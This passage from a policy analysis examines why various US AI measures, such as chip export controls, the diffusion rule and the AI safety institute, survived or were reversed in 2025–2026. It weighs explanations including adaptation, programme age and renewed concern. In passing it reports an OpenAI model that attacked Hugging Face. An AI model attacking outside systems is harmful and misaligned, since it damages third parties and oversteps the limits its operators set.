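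The effort needed to change a measure may also have mattered. Lutnick could redirect a testing team with an announcement, because people who can test an American model can also test a Chinese one. The diffusion rule's caps, exceptions and country groups depended on one another, and BIS abandoned its attempt in early 2026 to repeal only part of the rule.

### Whether people had already adapted

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that policies last longer when businesses and citizens make investments that depend on them. In *Reforms at Risk*, he studied American reforms in areas such as taxation, farm subsidies and airline deregulation, and found that lasting reforms broke up the old arrangement of interests around a policy. If reformers leave that arrangement in place, opponents can use it to reverse the change.

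Some government actions are also physically hard to reverse. Lowande and Poznansky separated executive orders that release, move or assign government property and staff from those that only set rules or procedures. Presidents later revoked 21% of the first kind and 30% of the others. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already destroyed much of the equipment, so the revocation had little practical effect.

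Biden's AI order mostly told agencies to write guidelines and collect reports, both of which a successor can stop. Measures that had barely begun also did badly. Exporters had not started to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS had not finalized the reporting system, and Colorado's act had not taken effect. The China controls, the institute and the rules on agencies' own use of AI were all operating by January 2025, and all continued in some form.

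The foundry rule is an exception, because the Trump administration kept it even though chip factories began to follow it only 11 days after Trump took office. Adapting to a rule also does not always protect a company. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 thresholds, but the April 2025 licence requirement still cost it about $4.5 billion.

The relaxation of chip controls may be harder to undo than the controls were. A later administration can refuse new licences, but it cannot take back the H200s that Chinese companies have already received.

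Age may matter independently of adaptation. Berry, Burden and Howell's study of how long federal programmes last, as summarised by Patashnik for the Niskanen Center, found that in each of its first ten years a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1% chance of being terminated outright. Programmes that survive their first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged. In January 2025, the oldest measure in the table, the China controls, was little more than two years old, and the diffusion rule was five days old. All eight measures were therefore in their first decade, so age could explain why so many changed but little of the difference between them.

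Patashnik and Zelizer add that opponents can leave a law in place but deny it funding, or pass new policies that make it irrelevant. Something similar happened to the diffusion rule, which formally remained in effect for 18 months although nobody enforced it. A study that counted only formal repeals would have classified the rule as surviving until November 2026.

### Demand after the events of 2026

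Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, and about the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face that summer, made the administration more willing to oversee frontier models. These events came too late to explain the 2025 decisions. Lutnick had relaunched the institute ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

These explanations do help account for the government's next steps, which were mostly new measures. It set up voluntary reviews before release and negotiated the September accord with six company leaders. At the accord's launch, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The reporting duty did not return, even though officials again wanted to examine powerful models before release.

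The same thing happened with chips: when the allegations about Nvidia's chief executive raised new alarm, BIS wrote a new rule that repealed the diffusion rule. Renewed concern does not seem to save a measure that officials have already abandoned. That concern may also be why the testing office lost its published reviews.

### Limits of the comparison

There are eight explanations, the three original ones and five rivals, and eight measures. With so few cases, several combinations of causes would explain the outcomes equally well.

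The causes also tend to occur together. A binding rule usually needs a statute, imposes costs on companies and comes with a security justification. The diffusion rule had all three features, so its failure cannot be attributed to any one of them. The cases are not independent either, because Lutnick's department handled the institute and both sets of chip rules, and some of the same companies lobbied on several measures.

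The best explanation depends on how survival is defined. If any continued operation counts, six of the eight measures survived. If only "kept" counts, one did, along with the states' power to pass AI laws, and the federal government runs neither. The strict definition therefore favours the explanation that measures survived because they were beyond the federal government's reach, while the looser one leaves more room for usefulness and industry acceptance as explanations.

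The period is also short, less than two years from Trump's inauguration to early December 2026. At the rates Berry, Burden and Howell found, fewer than one in ten programmes would change substantially or end in that time. At least seven of these eight measures did, which probably reflects how they were chosen more than AI policy in general, because well-known and disputed measures attract more attention than quiet ones.

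A better test would follow one measure as its legal basis changed and little else did. The AI OVERWATCH Act would provide such a test if it becomes law with the defence bill. It would make the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China compulsory, while the president would be the same and Nvidia would still want to sell them.
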